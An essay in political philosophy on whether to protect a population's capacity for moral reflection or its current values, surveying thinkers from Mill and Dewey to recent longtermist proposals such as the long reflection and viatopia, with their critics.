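# Protecting a population's capacity for reflection rather than its current values

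## What does it mean to protect how a population reflects rather than what it values?

Protecting a population's capacity for reflection is an idea in political philosophy about how to respond when people's values change. Many societies once accepted slavery, and most people now count its rejection as progress. Other changes look like losses, or came about through fraud and pressure. One response is to pick out the good *object-level values* and defend them. Object-level values are the particular things people hold to be good, right or important, such as piety, equality or national independence. Another response is to protect the *capacity for reflection*, which is people's ability, individually and together, to examine their beliefs and values, hear reasons and revise them. This response leaves open which values result.

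Suppose the share of adults in a town with a bullring who want the council to ban bullfights rises from forty to sixty percent in a year. In one version, the change comes through open argument. Vets and breeders speak at public meetings, the local paper prints letters from both camps, and families quarrel about it over dinner. In the other, the company behind the town's most popular news feed secretly alters it to promote footage of wounded bulls, all of it genuine, and bury posts by people who love the ring. The same fifth of the town changes sides in both versions, so the town ends up with the same opinions.

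Someone who wants to protect the town's current values objects to both changes, because in each case a tradition that most residents supported lost its majority, while someone who wants to protect reflection objects only to the altered feed. This second objection doesn't depend on any view about how bulls should be treated, so it would be just as strong if the company had buried the footage and driven support for a ban down to twenty percent. On this view, a *legitimate value change* is one that came about in an acceptable way, whatever the new values are.

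A poll can shift because people learned new facts, even if their values stayed the same. A resident who always cared about animals may answer differently after learning from a vet how a bull dies. Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, distinguishes three ways values themselves can change. A meat-eater who comes to think that animals matter morally has replaced one value with another. Someone who prizes courage and comes to prize compassion as well has added a value, and someone who extends honesty from "say nothing false" to "do not deceive" has refined one. Ammann argues that people have limited minds and keep meeting situations they had never pictured, so they cannot already have held a view, even a hidden one, about all of them. A sceptic could still hold that people's fundamental values stay fixed and only their views about means change, in which case protecting reflection would mean only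 protecting people's access to facts.

### Three things one might protect

A third person in the town might judge the two changes by where they led. This person wants to protect the values the residents would hold after ideal reflection, once they knew all the facts and had heard every argument. If they would then choose a ban, the altered feed moved the town in the right direction, and the secrecy was at worst a risky tactic. But even the public meetings moved the town in the wrong direction if ideal reflection would have kept the bullring open.

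We could protect three things: the values people hold now, the process by which they revise them, or the values an ideal process would end in. The last two are easy to confuse because "what people want on reflection" can refer to the process or to its result. But they call for very different conduct, since anyone who claims to already know the result has a reason to skip the process. Protecting present values, taken to its extreme, becomes *lock-in*, a state in which a set of values or institutions can no longer be revised.

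The standard philosophical account of revising values by reasons is reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls set out in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that a person begins with considered judgments, the ones she makes when she is reasonably well informed, is not frightened or upset, and has nothing to gain from the answer. She then looks for general principles that account for those judgments, and where a principle and a judgment clash, she revises one or the other until they agree. A resident of the town might think dogfights cruel and bullfights acceptable, and then notice that her reason for condemning dogfights, that nobody should make an animal suffer for entertainment, applies to bullfights too. She can stop accepting bullfights, or she can amend the principle, perhaps by deciding that a good life before the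 ring counts for something, and then see what else the amended principle would permit. In the narrow version of the method, she only makes her existing opinions consistent. In the wide version, which Rawls favoured, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from psychology or economics, and her views may change a great deal.

The course notes *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007) distinguish reflective equilibrium as a state that someone's beliefs might be in, as a method for doing philosophy, and as a theory of what justifies beliefs. Protecting the process means protecting people's ability to use the method, while protecting the endpoint means protecting the state. Rawls doubted that anyone could ever fully reach the state, and he allowed that even a single person might have no unique equilibrium, since where she stops can depend on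 the judgments she starts from and the course her reflection takes. The problem seems much larger for a town of ten thousand, which may have no single endpoint to protect. In his later work Rawls hoped that people with different religions and philosophies would converge on shared liberal political principles, each for their own reasons, but they could agree on those principles and still disagree about bullfights.

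The method has weaknesses. Richard Brandt objected that a person can make her opinions agree with one another even if none of them was credible to begin with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a 2015 study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman in which the order and wording of cases swayed professional philosophers' judgments, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. Defenders answer that a person who learns about such effects can allow for them. That is a fair reply, but it makes good reflection depend on someone having found the bias and told her about it.

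### Where the capacity lies

Reflective equilibrium usually describes one person's thinking. A population's capacity for reflection has parts that don't belong to any one person, and it helps to consider that capacity at three levels.

- **Individual skills and habits.** These include checking a claim before repeating it, noticing that one's own principle condemns one's own practice, and hearing an opponent out.
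- **Social practices and institutions.** Schools, the press, courts, science and assemblies train people to reason, bring disputes into the open and give errors a chance to come to light.
- **The information environment.** This is the supply of claims and arguments that actually reach people, along with the signs that let them tell who is speaking and why.

The company in the town changed only the information environment. The residents were as clever as before, the newspaper still came out and the council still met. A related term, *epistemic health*, refers to how well a society's practices and institutions let it form, test and correct beliefs. The capacity for reflection also covers values.

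People can each reason well and still reason badly as a group, so the two levels are worth separating. The blog post *Information Cascades Revisited* (2012), from The Noisy Channel, describes a classroom experiment devised by Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt that shows this. An urn holds three marbles, either two red and one blue or two blue and one red, with equal chances. Students come up one at a time, draw a marble, look at it privately, put it back, and announce a guess about the majority colour. Suppose the first two draw blue and say "blue", and the third draws red. She can work out that the other two saw blue, so she has two blue draws against one red, which makes a blue majority twice as likely as a red one. She says "blue". The fourth student learns nothing about her marble from her guess, so the fourth is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after.

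If the urn holds two reds, the first two students will both draw blue one time in nine, and the whole class will then be wrong. A wrong run can also start later, so about one large class in five settles on the wrong colour, assuming that a student whose evidence is evenly balanced announces the colour she drew. A hundred students who pooled their draws would be wrong less than one time in a thousand. Every student reasoned correctly from the evidence she had, but the rule made them announce their guesses without showing their marbles. Showing the marbles would fix the problem without requiring anyone to reason better.

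The mechanism works whenever people treat their neighbours' verdicts as evidence, and they do that with moral verdicts too. It can therefore affect views on bullfighting, even though a moral question, unlike a question about what is in an urn, may not have a right answer. A resident with private doubts about bullfighting may keep them to herself because everyone else seems content, when half of them are keeping quiet for the same reason.

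Talking things over does not reliably solve the problem. In a hidden-profile task, everyone in a group knows the points in favour of the worse option, but each member knows only part of the case for the better one. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* reports a version in which the experimenters gave members common preferences and paid them for choosing well, yet the groups still mostly picked the worse option. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch combined 72 studies covering 4,795 groups and found that teams that shared more information performed better in every condition they compared. These groups had a task to complete, so the result applies only loosely to a town's moral argument.

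Individual and group rationality can also differ in the other direction. In *The Independence Thesis*, Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks model a community of researchers, such as doctors choosing among treatments. Each doctor sees her own results and those of her immediate colleagues. They prove that a method that would be irrational for a doctor working alone can be acceptable, or even required, when a community uses it. One reason is that a doctor who sticks with an unfashionable treatment keeps producing evidence about it that the others would have stopped collecting. Rich and Liu (2024), in *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, are wary of explaining real groups' successes by their members' irrationality, and prefer to describe the cascade case as cooperation in the pursuit of knowledge. A student who said "red" after two blues would lower her own chance of being right but give the class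 new evidence. Whichever description is better, teaching every resident critical thinking would not by itself secure the town's capacity to reflect.

### Mill, Dewey and Gutmann

The idea has a long history in arguments about free speech and democracy. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that although most people judge most questions badly, human opinion is not in a worse state because people can correct their mistakes through experience and through discussion that shows them how to interpret it. A judgment therefore deserves trust only while "the means of setting it right are kept constantly at hand". Mill thought it reasonable to act on an opinion that has survived every challenge, but not to forbid challenges to it, because openness to challenge is the only ground for confidence in it. He therefore rejected the argument that governments, which already levy taxes and wage wars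 on fallible judgment, may suppress dangerous doctrines on the same basis. He deliberately applied this reasoning to belief in God and commonly accepted moral doctrines, the examples least favourable to his side. He also refused to exempt beliefs on the ground that society needs them, since a belief's usefulness is as open to dispute as its truth.

Mill was writing mainly about silencing, and the company in the town silenced nobody: defenders of the bullring could post as much as they liked. But he also observed that facts and arguments have no effect on a mind unless somebody brings them before it, and a feed that buries one side's case keeps people from seeing it. Counting the altered feed as an injury requires extending his argument from the freedom to speak to the conditions under which people hear each other.

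John Dewey, the American pragmatist, saw democracy as a kind of inquiry. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Political Philosophy*, he thought inquiry begins when habits run into trouble and people have to stop and work out what to do. They may find a new means to their goal or revise the goal. A walker who finds a giant rock across the path to the beach can look for a way round, and can also ask whether the beach is worth the climb. Dewey thought of values in general as answers to problems, which can outlive the circumstances that made them useful. He thought a society could work out its standard of success during the inquiry and didn't need a fixed one at the start. *Epistemic Democracy Without Truth* (Fuerstein, 2019) takes this to be the main difference between Dewey and those who value democracy for tracking the truth, since Dewey judged a decision by whether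 people were satisfied with it on reflection. Someone can therefore want to protect reflection without believing there are moral truths for it to find.

Dewey cared less about majorities than about how they form, which is where the two versions of the town differ. In *Democracy and Education* (1916) he contrasted a society that wants to improve itself through change with one that aims only to perpetuate its customs. He offered two tests of a community's quality: how many and how varied are the interests its members knowingly share, and how freely does it deal with other groups? A gang of thieves does badly on both, because its members have little in common except plunder and good reason to keep to themselves. He argued that isolation makes a group's ideals rigid. He did not believe that the habits of inquiry come naturally, and he thought that propaganda and powerlessness could wear them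 down. His contemporary Walter Lippmann concluded that because modern life is complex, decisions should go to experts. Dewey replied that experts have biases too, and need correction from the people who live with the results.

In *Democracy & Democratic Education*, the political philosopher Amy Gutmann (1993) applies this idea to schools. She rejects the view that schools should teach children the single correct way to live, and also the view that they should stay neutral among ways of life and maximise the child's freedom to choose. She proposes "conscious social reproduction" instead, meaning that citizens should be able to reshape their society knowingly and not merely copy it. She derives three principles from this. Nonrepression forbids the state, and any group within it, to use education to stifle rational consideration of different ways of life. Nondiscrimination extends that protection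 to every child. The third principle is democratic deliberation, in which people exchange reasons before they decide. These principles bind majorities too, so a town would be wrong to teach its children never to question the bullring even if ninety percent of voters supported it.

Gutmann gives an example of success. In a Brooklyn high school, a teacher asked a class whether the United States was right to drop the atomic bomb on Hiroshima, and kept pressing the students on how they knew what they claimed. By the end, most of them had argued from several sides. Gutmann values such a lesson more for the students' growing willingness and ability to reason with people they disagree with than for the history they learn. She acknowledges that nonrepression, which requires schools to teach veracity, nonviolence, toleration and mutual respect, is not neutral among conceptions of the good life.

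Several questions must be settled before anyone could protect a town's reflection in practice. A resident who loved the bullring may ask why the way it was defeated should console her. If there is a good answer, she will want to know what counts as damage to reflection. A secretly altered feed presumably does, but a moving documentary or a sermon is harder to classify. Someone would also have to measure whether the town's capacity for reflection was rising or falling, which a poll about bullfights cannot show. Gutmann's admission raises the question of whose values the protection favours, which she and William Galston have disagreed about in the case of schooling. Another question is who may enforce the protection. A council with the power to correct the news feed could use that power much as the company did, and Mill opposed coercing adults for their own good.

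## Why protect the process of reflection instead of current values?

The resident who loved the bullring asks why she should be consoled that her side lost through open argument. One answer is that she might have been wrong about bullfighting, in which case she would presumably want the town to be able to find that out. Another is that the winners might be wrong, in which case she needs a town where she can still win people back. Both answers depend on claims about how often societies go wrong and how well they recover.

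### The argument from past mistakes

In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015), the philosopher Evan Williams argues that his own society is probably committing a moral catastrophe without knowing it. By this he means serious wrongdoing (closer to death or slavery than to insult) that happens on a large scale and for which many members of the society share responsibility. He thinks nearly every society in history has committed one, often in good conscience, and he sees no reason to think his own is different. The Romans, for example, congratulated themselves on having abolished human sacrifice while they crucified people and kept slaves.

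We can set out the argument for protecting reflection like this:

1. Almost every past society was confident in its values and seriously wrong about some of them.
2. Our grounds for confidence are no better than theirs were.
3. So we are probably seriously wrong about something too, though we can't say what.
4. If we protect our current values, we protect the mistakes along with the rest.
5. If we protect our capacity for reflection, we have a chance of finding the mistakes.
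6. So we should protect our capacity for reflection in preference to our current values.

Williams argues for the first three steps, and his practical advice is close to the conclusion. He wants societies to treat moral inquiry as urgent, and to save resources and stay flexible so they can change course quickly once they find a mistake.

He gives another argument for the third step. We might be 95 percent sure that each of fifteen of our practices, such as how we imprison people, how little we give to the very poor and how we treat animals, is not a catastrophe. If the fifteen judgments are independent, the chance that all of them are right is 0.95 to the fifteenth power, or about 46 percent. It is then more likely than not that at least one of the practices is catastrophic. Some of them could be catastrophic even without exotic assumptions. Americans slaughter about a hundred million pigs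 a year, so if a pig's death matters even a hundredth as much as a person's, the slaughter is equivalent to a million human deaths a year.

The 46 percent figure depends heavily on the fifteen judgments being independent. Someone who derives them all from a single moral theory may be right about all of them or wrong about all of them, and in that extreme case she can stay 95 percent confident in the whole list. Williams points to an effect that lowers the figure instead. Some mistakes exclude each other, since we can't be punishing criminals both too harshly and too leniently, and the probabilities of such mistakes add up. Fifteen of them at 5 percent each would leave only a 25 percent chance of having avoided them all.

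The first premise involves circular reasoning. We call the Romans wrong because their values differ from ours, but if we doubt our own values, we should also doubt that verdict. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse from Forethought, which researches how advanced AI might change the world, argues similarly that modern values shaped us, so history naturally looks to us like a climb towards them. I think a weaker version of the premise survives, though. Roman and modern views on slavery contradict each other, so at least one confident society was wrong. Even this version assumes, as Williams does openly, that there are moral truths to be wrong about. People who reject that assumption could instead say that a society is mistaken when its members would give up some of their values if they understood more.

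Step 5 has a bigger gap, because reflection can also lead people to abandon values that were right. Take a yes-or-no question, such as whether bullfighting is acceptable. Suppose that when the town has the wrong answer, it has a 2 percent chance each year of correcting it, and that when it has the right answer, it has a 1 percent chance each year of abandoning it. In the long run the town will be right two-thirds of the time, since 2/(2 + 1) = 2/3. If it made today's answer permanent, its chance of being right would stay at whatever it is today. A resident who is 95 percent sure of today's answer should prefer to make it permanent, unless the town's yearly chance of correcting a wrong answer is at least nineteen times its chance of abandoning a right one.

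So our fallibility justifies leaving values open only if reflection removes mistakes more reliably than it creates them, and much more reliably on questions where we are already nearly certain. Interviewing MacAskill on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel raised the worry that if moral progress is a random walk and we have had a lucky run, another thousand years of it might undo our gains. MacAskill answered that moral change isn't random in general, because the quality of arguments is one influence on what people believe, though he thinks it is "a weak force, unfortunately". Toby Ord, another philosopher, suggests in *The Precipice* (2020) that societies can strengthen it by encouraging rigorous debate, which makes truth count for more among the things that help an idea spread. That is a reason to protect the capacity for reflection, but not a reason to let values drift.

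### Shared interests and permanent errors

A second argument applies even to people who are sure they are right. Supporters and opponents of the bullring don't know which side will have the majority in thirty years. Whichever side is in the minority then will want the freedom to speak, honest news and another vote, so both have a reason to support those arrangements now. Political theorists use the same reasoning when they say that losing parties accept election results because they expect to have other chances to win. *Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) repeats this explanation.

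This argument is most persuasive to people who are unsure of their prospects. A faction that expects to rule permanently and a believer who thinks exposure to rival arguments could damn her children both have much less to gain from keeping the question open. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that most people today have little interest in open-ended moral reflection. Many would find the idea senseless, expect their views to survive it unchanged, or see the person they would become as alien and unwelcome.

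The third argument is that locking in a mistake makes it permanent. A mistake that a society has a 2 percent chance of correcting each year lasts fifty years on average, but one that it locks in lasts as long as the society does. MacAskill worries most that a society's values are probably mistaken and could also become permanent. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* quotes and criticises a passage in which he compares the present to molten glass, which people can still shape but which may soon set. In another passage, quoted in *On What we Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), he advises removing the risk of lock-in altogether if possible. If some lock-in will happen anyway, he would push for values that are "open-minded, ecumenical, and morally exploratory". A reviewer for Prospect agreed with this part of his book and called such values "meta-values", dispositions that help a society improve its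 current beliefs about sex or religion.

The claim that society is unusually easy to change now and will become rigid later is contentious, according to the critical posts. The more specific fear is that advanced AI could enforce a set of values indefinitely, because it would not age or change its mind. Goldstein and Salib point out that the best-known version of this argument assumes a single institution with uncontested military and economic dominance, and no such institution has ever existed. They add that elections, divided powers and individual rights exist partly to stop one from emerging. These points suggest that lock-in is less likely, but the loss would be nearly as great if it happened. They also give people who fear lock-in a reason to protect those safeguards.

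### Why keeping good values isn't enough

A town could keep all its values and still do something dreadful if its people came to believe false things about their victims. Williams compares two antisemites, one who believes genocide is a just punishment for rejecting Jesus and one who believes all Jews belong to a plot to overthrow civilisation. The second man's mistake is factual. He wants to defend civilisation, as most people do, and ends up supporting the same murders.

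The philosopher Allen Buchanan has built a research programme around this kind of case. In *Social Moral Epistemology* (2002), he used the title phrase to mean the study of how institutions and social practices spread or correct the beliefs on which people's moral conduct depends. He considered its bearing on liberal political theory in *Political Liberalism and Social Epistemology* (2004). People get most of what they know from others and usually can't check it. In *Philosophy and public policy* (2009), Buchanan argues that this dependence lets others exploit people's moral powers. Someone who can make you believe that a group is dangerous, for example, can use your sense of duty against that group. He thinks philosophers who work on practical ethics have concentrated too much on finding correct principles and neglected this "subversion of morality". To guard against it, he argues, people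 and institutions need protective meta-virtues. One example might be a habit of asking for more evidence whenever a belief would excuse cruelty.

If Buchanan is right, someone who wants to protect the town's values should also protect the way its people form beliefs, because otherwise those values can end up serving almost any purpose. He also holds people responsible for the surroundings in which others form their beliefs, and *Responsibility for Ideological Beliefs* (Buchanan, 2025) argues that organisations can be blameworthy for creating an environment that makes harmful beliefs more likely. By that standard, a company that rigged a news feed to spread contempt for a minority would deserve blame even if it never told a lie.

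*Knowing what justice means and being committed to it*, a reply to Buchanan, questions whether values and factual beliefs can be separated so neatly. It suggests that someone who can't see the injustice around her may not firmly grasp the principles of justice. Perhaps a person who readily believes the worst about a minority never cared about justice in the way she supposed. That seems true of some people but doubtful for a child whose parents, teachers and clergy all taught her those beliefs. In practice, some beliefs, especially religious ones, may also resist correction even where institutions work well.

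### Proposals for a reflective future

Most of the detailed plans for protecting reflection come from longtermists, who hold that the effects of our actions on the very distant future matter enormously. In each plan, they try to answer what a society should secure when it doesn't yet know what it ought to want.

Ord and MacAskill proposed a *long reflection*. *what is existential security* describes Ord's strategy in three phases. Humanity first reaches existential security, where the risk of extinction or permanent ruin is low and stays low. It then takes its time to think about what is worth doing. In the last phase it acts on the answer, perhaps by settling other star systems. Ord asks that people be confident enough about the broad direction before they take a step they can't reverse, such as remaking human biology, but they don't have to settle every question of ethics before the last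 phase. He has suggested that the reflection might take centuries or more, and MacAskill once mentioned a million years.

Forethought's *Viatopia*, which MacAskill published in January 2026, describes a more general aim. It defines viatopia, roughly "by way of this place", as "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". A society can aim for this without knowing its final destination, just as lost hikers can head for higher ground to get a better view. MacAskill contrasts viatopia with utopianism, which aims at a finished picture of the ideal society, and notes that earlier generations' utopias mostly look horrible to us. He also contrasts it with solving the most urgent problem first and then the next. He sees much to like in that approach, but thinks it gives no guidance when many huge problems arrive together and their solutions conflict, as might happen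 if AI advances very fast.

MacAskill bases his account of what belongs in a viatopia on Rawls's *primary goods*, which are things a rational person wants whatever else she wants, such as health and freedom of thought. *Societal primary goods* help a society whatever future its people are aiming for. His provisional list includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, gains from trade and a very low risk of catastrophe. Whether such goods serve every set of values equally is open to dispute. He adds conditions that help a society choose its direction. People should be able and willing to reflect on their values, better arguments should tend to win over time, many futures should remain possible, and nobody should be able to overturn these arrangements easily. The long reflection is one form a viatopia could take.

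The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt calls the goal *good reflective governance*. He borrows the idea of a basin of attraction from the mathematics of dynamical systems. A marble released anywhere inside a bowl settles at the bottom, and a small push won't get it out. Extinction is one such basin because it is irreversible. Cotton-Barratt thinks a civilisation with good enough habits of reflection would be in another, because it would notice and repair flaws in its own decision-making and take care to hand on something at least as good to its successors. If so, we need only get close enough for the process to improve itself, and we don't have to design the final institutions.

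He is also wary of his own idea, because self-sustaining reflection could settle into a bad state, for instance under a thoughtful dictatorship that never saw what mattered. People would then have no more reason to leave that state than if they had settled into a good one. Nobody yet knows what good reflective governance requires, so he thinks it is too early to commit to a particular version. He reckons that detailed plans stop working at around twenty years, and for now he favours broadly encouraging truth-seeking, cooperation and sincerity, along with more research into what good reflection involves.

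The AI researcher Paul Christiano starts from the pressure that rivals put on each other. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about how to live and also compete for money and power. Competition pushes each of them to adopt whatever ideas and allies will help them win, and after many years they may have become people neither of them wanted to be. They could agree to stop competing while they think, but that would mean halting arms races and any economic growth that gave one of them an edge. Christiano instead proposes *decoupling* competition from deliberation. Alice and Bob each hand the competition to AI systems that reliably do what their owner intends. The systems earn money and keep their owners safe while Alice and Bob take their time working out what they want. Alice and Bob then tell the systems how to use the influence the systems have gathered.

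Christiano doesn't expect deliberation to be cleanly separated from competition. Alice and Bob need to talk to each other to learn, and every conversation gives each a chance to manipulate the other. The balance of power can also shift. Early on, when neither knows who will come out ahead, both might happily promise to treat each other with respect. If they deliberate slowly while their machines compete at full speed, one of them may become far more powerful before they reach any agreement, and would then have less reason to promise anything.

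### How much could bad deliberation cost?

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about philosophy, answered Christiano's proposal with a more pessimistic view of how people think when nothing forces them to think well. He argued that the habits of reasoning we now take for granted came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely through conquest, or because other societies copied them to avoid conquest and to catch up in living standards. Without that pressure, he suggested, a society's standards of reasoning may decline or drift without anyone knowing how to stop it.

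Dai suggested two ways this could happen. People choose beliefs partly to show what sort of people they are and whose side they are on, so standards of argument can drift as fashions do. New technology can also disrupt good habits without anyone intending it, and he gave cable news and social media as examples. He also asked why anyone would keep arguing carefully, or at all, if machines took over the competition for resources, since much of what people say in public is an attempt to win status, allies or a better job.

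Dai asked what fraction of the future's potential value humanity would lose because people fail to deliberate correctly, for example by being persuaded of a bad idea and then asking their AI systems to lock it in. He estimated more than 50 percent. Christiano guessed about 10 percent from "easy" failures, which the wisest people alive today would avoid, and another 10 percent from "hard" ones. He thought competitive discipline might halve the easy losses but would do little about most of the hard ones.

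These are guesses, with no data behind the percentages, and I wouldn't put weight on the exact figures, but they help show where Christiano and Dai disagree. On Christiano's numbers, removing competition would lose about five percentage points, which might be acceptable in exchange for a calmer process. Dai thinks competition may be what made good deliberation possible, so removing it could ruin the whole project. Even so, Christiano's combined 20 percent was enough for him to rate bad deliberation as comparable in importance to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He estimated that bad deliberation receives between a tenth and a hundredth of the investment that alignment does.

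Christiano said he saw little evidence for the permanent decline that Dai feared. Dai conceded that direct evidence would be hard to find, but pointed to what he saw as severe decline today, including people close to him who could not be argued out of believing that an American election had been stolen. These examples show that reasoning can get worse, but not that the decline is permanent, as an estimate above 50 percent requires. Christiano still took the underlying point seriously, admitting that he often feels relieved that some bad habits of thought will probably die out under pressure, and that he finds it a bit frightening to imagine a world where everyone must wait for people to come to their senses. He suggested keeping safer forms of competition, such as countries competing to be good places to live, and was inclined to support some "paternalistic" limits on binding commitments.

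### Would everyone's reflection lead to the same place?

In the example of the bullring town, one observer judged the vote by what the residents would want after ideal reflection. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that this standard picks out anything definite. He criticises *idealizing subjectivism*, the view that what is valuable for you is whatever an idealised version of you would value. This view allows that you can be mistaken about what is valuable for you, without supposing that value exists independently of anyone's attitudes. But its defenders have to say which idealisation counts, and Carlsmith considers the obvious candidates in turn.

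The first is full information. A being that knew everything relevant would need a mind far larger than any human's, and Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. "Galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with tiny mirrored machines that bounce light in complicated patterns. He can't explain why to the ordinary Joe, who would prefer happy puppies. It's unclear whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or turned into an alien. Information may not settle the matter even in simpler cases. Suppose a novel with no falsehoods in it reliably turns altruists into egoists. An altruist will call this brainwashing before she reads the novel and insight afterward. The order in which someone reads books and meets people might also change which values she ends up with.

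Letting each person choose the procedure she trusts is risky, because people are often torn about which to trust and can be wrong about it. Someone might pick a procedure that locked in her beliefs before she had learned much. Appealing to the procedure she would choose if she were idealised doesn't help, because that assumes we already know how to idealise her. Her approval of the procedure afterwards wouldn't show that it was a good one, since a brainwashed cultist would also approve of the procedure that produced him.

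Carlsmith still sees a use for reflection. He suggests treating a person's plausible idealised selves as advisers, whom she can choose to follow or not. Nearly all of them might agree that she shouldn't devote her life to torturing cats, even if they disagree about much else. His argument counts more against protecting an ideal endpoint than against protecting the process. But it also means that choosing a process is partly a choice about values, because a town that gives more weight to consistency may end up with different values from a town that gives more weight to tradition.

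MacAskill and Moorhouse reach a similar conclusion about whole societies. They ask whether most people with power would come to understand what makes the future good and would want to bring it about. Present agreement is weak evidence that they would, because people agree mainly on things that are useful for many purposes. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter will both want to cure diseases, but with enough technology they will want to build very different lives. Some present agreement also comes from pressure to conform. In 1890, after intense pressure from the federal government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy, which the church had endorsed.

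They also observe that humanity has done very little moral reflection so far. Two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions will still be close together after ten metres, but far apart after a hundred miles. Similarly, people whose values are close now could end up far apart after much more reflection. Better information should remove some disagreements, since people who argue about euthanasia may really be arguing about its consequences, but it won't remove them all.

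The main argument is that people's moral views may not converge, whether or not objective moral truths exist. If they do exist, they may well strike most people as bizarre, so people might accept them without being motivated by them, or avoid learning them. If they don't, people with different starting points have no obvious reason to reach the same views. Two people could both become classical utilitarians, who want the greatest total happiness, and still disagree about which experiences are best and what kinds of minds to create to have them.

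Goldstein and Salib are more hopeful about people who avoid moral truths. A man who flees to the desert to escape unwelcome arguments may die there and leave no followers. A preacher who talks to everyone spreads his views but risks having his mind changed. If open exchange favours truth over catchiness, the preacher's strategy should win. MacAskill's weak force of argument depends on the same assumption, and Dai would say that it holds only while isolation puts people at a disadvantage.

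MacAskill and Moorhouse judge convergence by a very high standard, which is whether it would lead humanity to achieve most of the value it possibly could. A town can live with much less agreement. It might, for example, keep the bullring but forbid killing the bulls, which both sides could dislike less than losing outright. MacAskill and Moorhouse also put more hope in bargains of this kind than in consensus. In their example, people with conventional values take the Milky Way, those who want the largest possible total of happiness take the other reachable galaxies, and each group gets nearly everything it hoped for. Bargains need more than one party with power, so doubts about convergence are also a reason to keep power spread out. If everyone's reflection did lead to the same truth, it would matter much less who was in charge, because even a world dictator might eventually reach it.

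### Who would hold everyone else back?

The economist Robin Hanson called the long reflection a "crazy bad idea" in 2021. He argues that many small choices, each reversible, can add up within decades to a change that nobody could practically undo. Preventing such changes for centuries would require restraining far more of human life than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic would, and Hanson thinks the body doing the restraining would deserve the name "world government". He predicts that people living under it would get used to a static world of discussion and come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, any small group could block the ending, and the discussion could go on forever, which would be the kind of lock-in the plan was meant to avoid.

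Ord has a partial answer. He expects that a bare minimum of binding international rules would be enough to stop one or two countries from wrecking humanity's future, and he warns that a world government could itself lock in bad values. That reduces the danger in the first phase but leaves open who would stop a company from launching a starship in the second. Cotton-Barratt avoids the problem by having people reflect while life goes on, taking up new questions as they arise, rather than in a separate period. *Long reflection*, an encyclopaedia entry on a forum for the effective altruism movement, raises a similar doubt about dividing the future into strictly sequential stages. Without those stages, most of Hanson's objection no longer applies, but the plan becomes much vaguer.

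The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argue for liberal institutions, by which they mean markets under democratic government. They call longtermist plans "faint-hearted" liberalism because the plans sound liberal in the abstract but could turn out otherwise in practice. They calculate that an economy growing by 3 percent a year becomes more than 360 times as large in two centuries, which is enough to transform a society. So a two-hundred-year period of reflection before radical change would have to forbid even modest growth.

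Goldstein and Salib consider two gentler readings of the proposal. Perhaps liberal societies have already been reflecting for centuries, in which case it's unclear what the proposal adds. Or perhaps an artificial superintelligence could do the reflecting in an hour. Either people would then have to obey its conclusions, which is illiberal, or it would have to persuade them like anyone else and might well fail.

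One objection to viatopia concerns MacAskill's formal definition, which calls a society a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible future. Suppose a small group of well-meaning people could attempt a coup with a 20 percent chance of success and, if they succeeded, would produce a society at 50 percent of the best possible value. Liberal institutions would reach 45 percent for certain. If failure is worth nothing, the coup has an expected value of 10 percent (0.2 × 50). It is therefore a much worse choice than liberal institutions, yet only the coup could produce a society that meets the definition.

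I don't think this objection is very damaging. Defining a destination doesn't settle which risks to take to get there, so a viatopian can choose the 45 percent like anybody else. The example does show what could go wrong if people treated the threshold as a goal to reach regardless of the sacrifice.

Goldstein and Salib's positive case is stronger. Voters can correct errors without knowing which policy is best, as long as they notice that things are going badly and remove whoever is in charge. Democracies can also change their own rules, through amendments and new voting systems, so they can fix the way they correct errors as well as particular policies. Goldstein and Salib think this will matter more in a future where people are less sure which policies work and a ruler might live for centuries.

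But this kind of correction responds to people who can vote, buy things or make trouble. The United States held regular elections for more than seventy years while millions of people there were enslaved and could not vote. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that many of the past's great moral improvements came about because mistreated groups protested and organised. Chickens, which humans kill at a rate of around 200 million a day, can't do this, and future engineers might create digital minds that never complain. The catastrophes Williams worries about often have victims like these, who don't show up in prices or polls. Goldstein and Salib reply that liberalism doesn't depend on moral progress, because markets serve people's preferences even when people are selfish. But they grant that lock-in looks worse on theories that don't reduce welfare to satisfying preferences.

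So in practice, both sides have reason to want elections, free speech, divided power and widely shared wealth. Those who favor protecting reflection can add attention to victims whom these institutions overlook. Their critics are right that nobody has shown how to pause the rest of history while people think. For the bullring town, protecting reflection would mean repairing the institutions it already has while its people continue to argue and vote.

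### When good reflection goes wrong

Suppose the town debates as well as any town could. The meetings are open, the newspaper is honest, and everyone hears the other side. Seventy percent of the residents then vote to drive out a small religious minority. If all that matters is that values change in an acceptable way, it is hard to say what is wrong with the vote.

A defender of reflection might insist that no sound process could end in such a vote, so there must have been a hidden flaw. Sometimes there is one, and Buchanan's work suggests looking first for a false belief about the minority. But if she assumes a flaw before checking, she is judging the process by its results, which means she is protecting a particular value, toleration, even though she calls it reflection.

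A better reply is that some rights are part of the process. The families who are driven out can't speak at the next meeting, and anyone who sympathised with them will have learned to keep quiet. Expelling them therefore damages the town's ability to discover that the expulsion was a mistake. Gutmann's principles for schools bind majorities for much the same reason. This argument supports rights such as life, liberty, education, speech and the vote, but it doesn't protect the bulls, because they can't take part in the debate. It also gives an odd account of the wrong done to the families, whose main complaint is surely that they lost their homes, rather than that the debate lost some participants.

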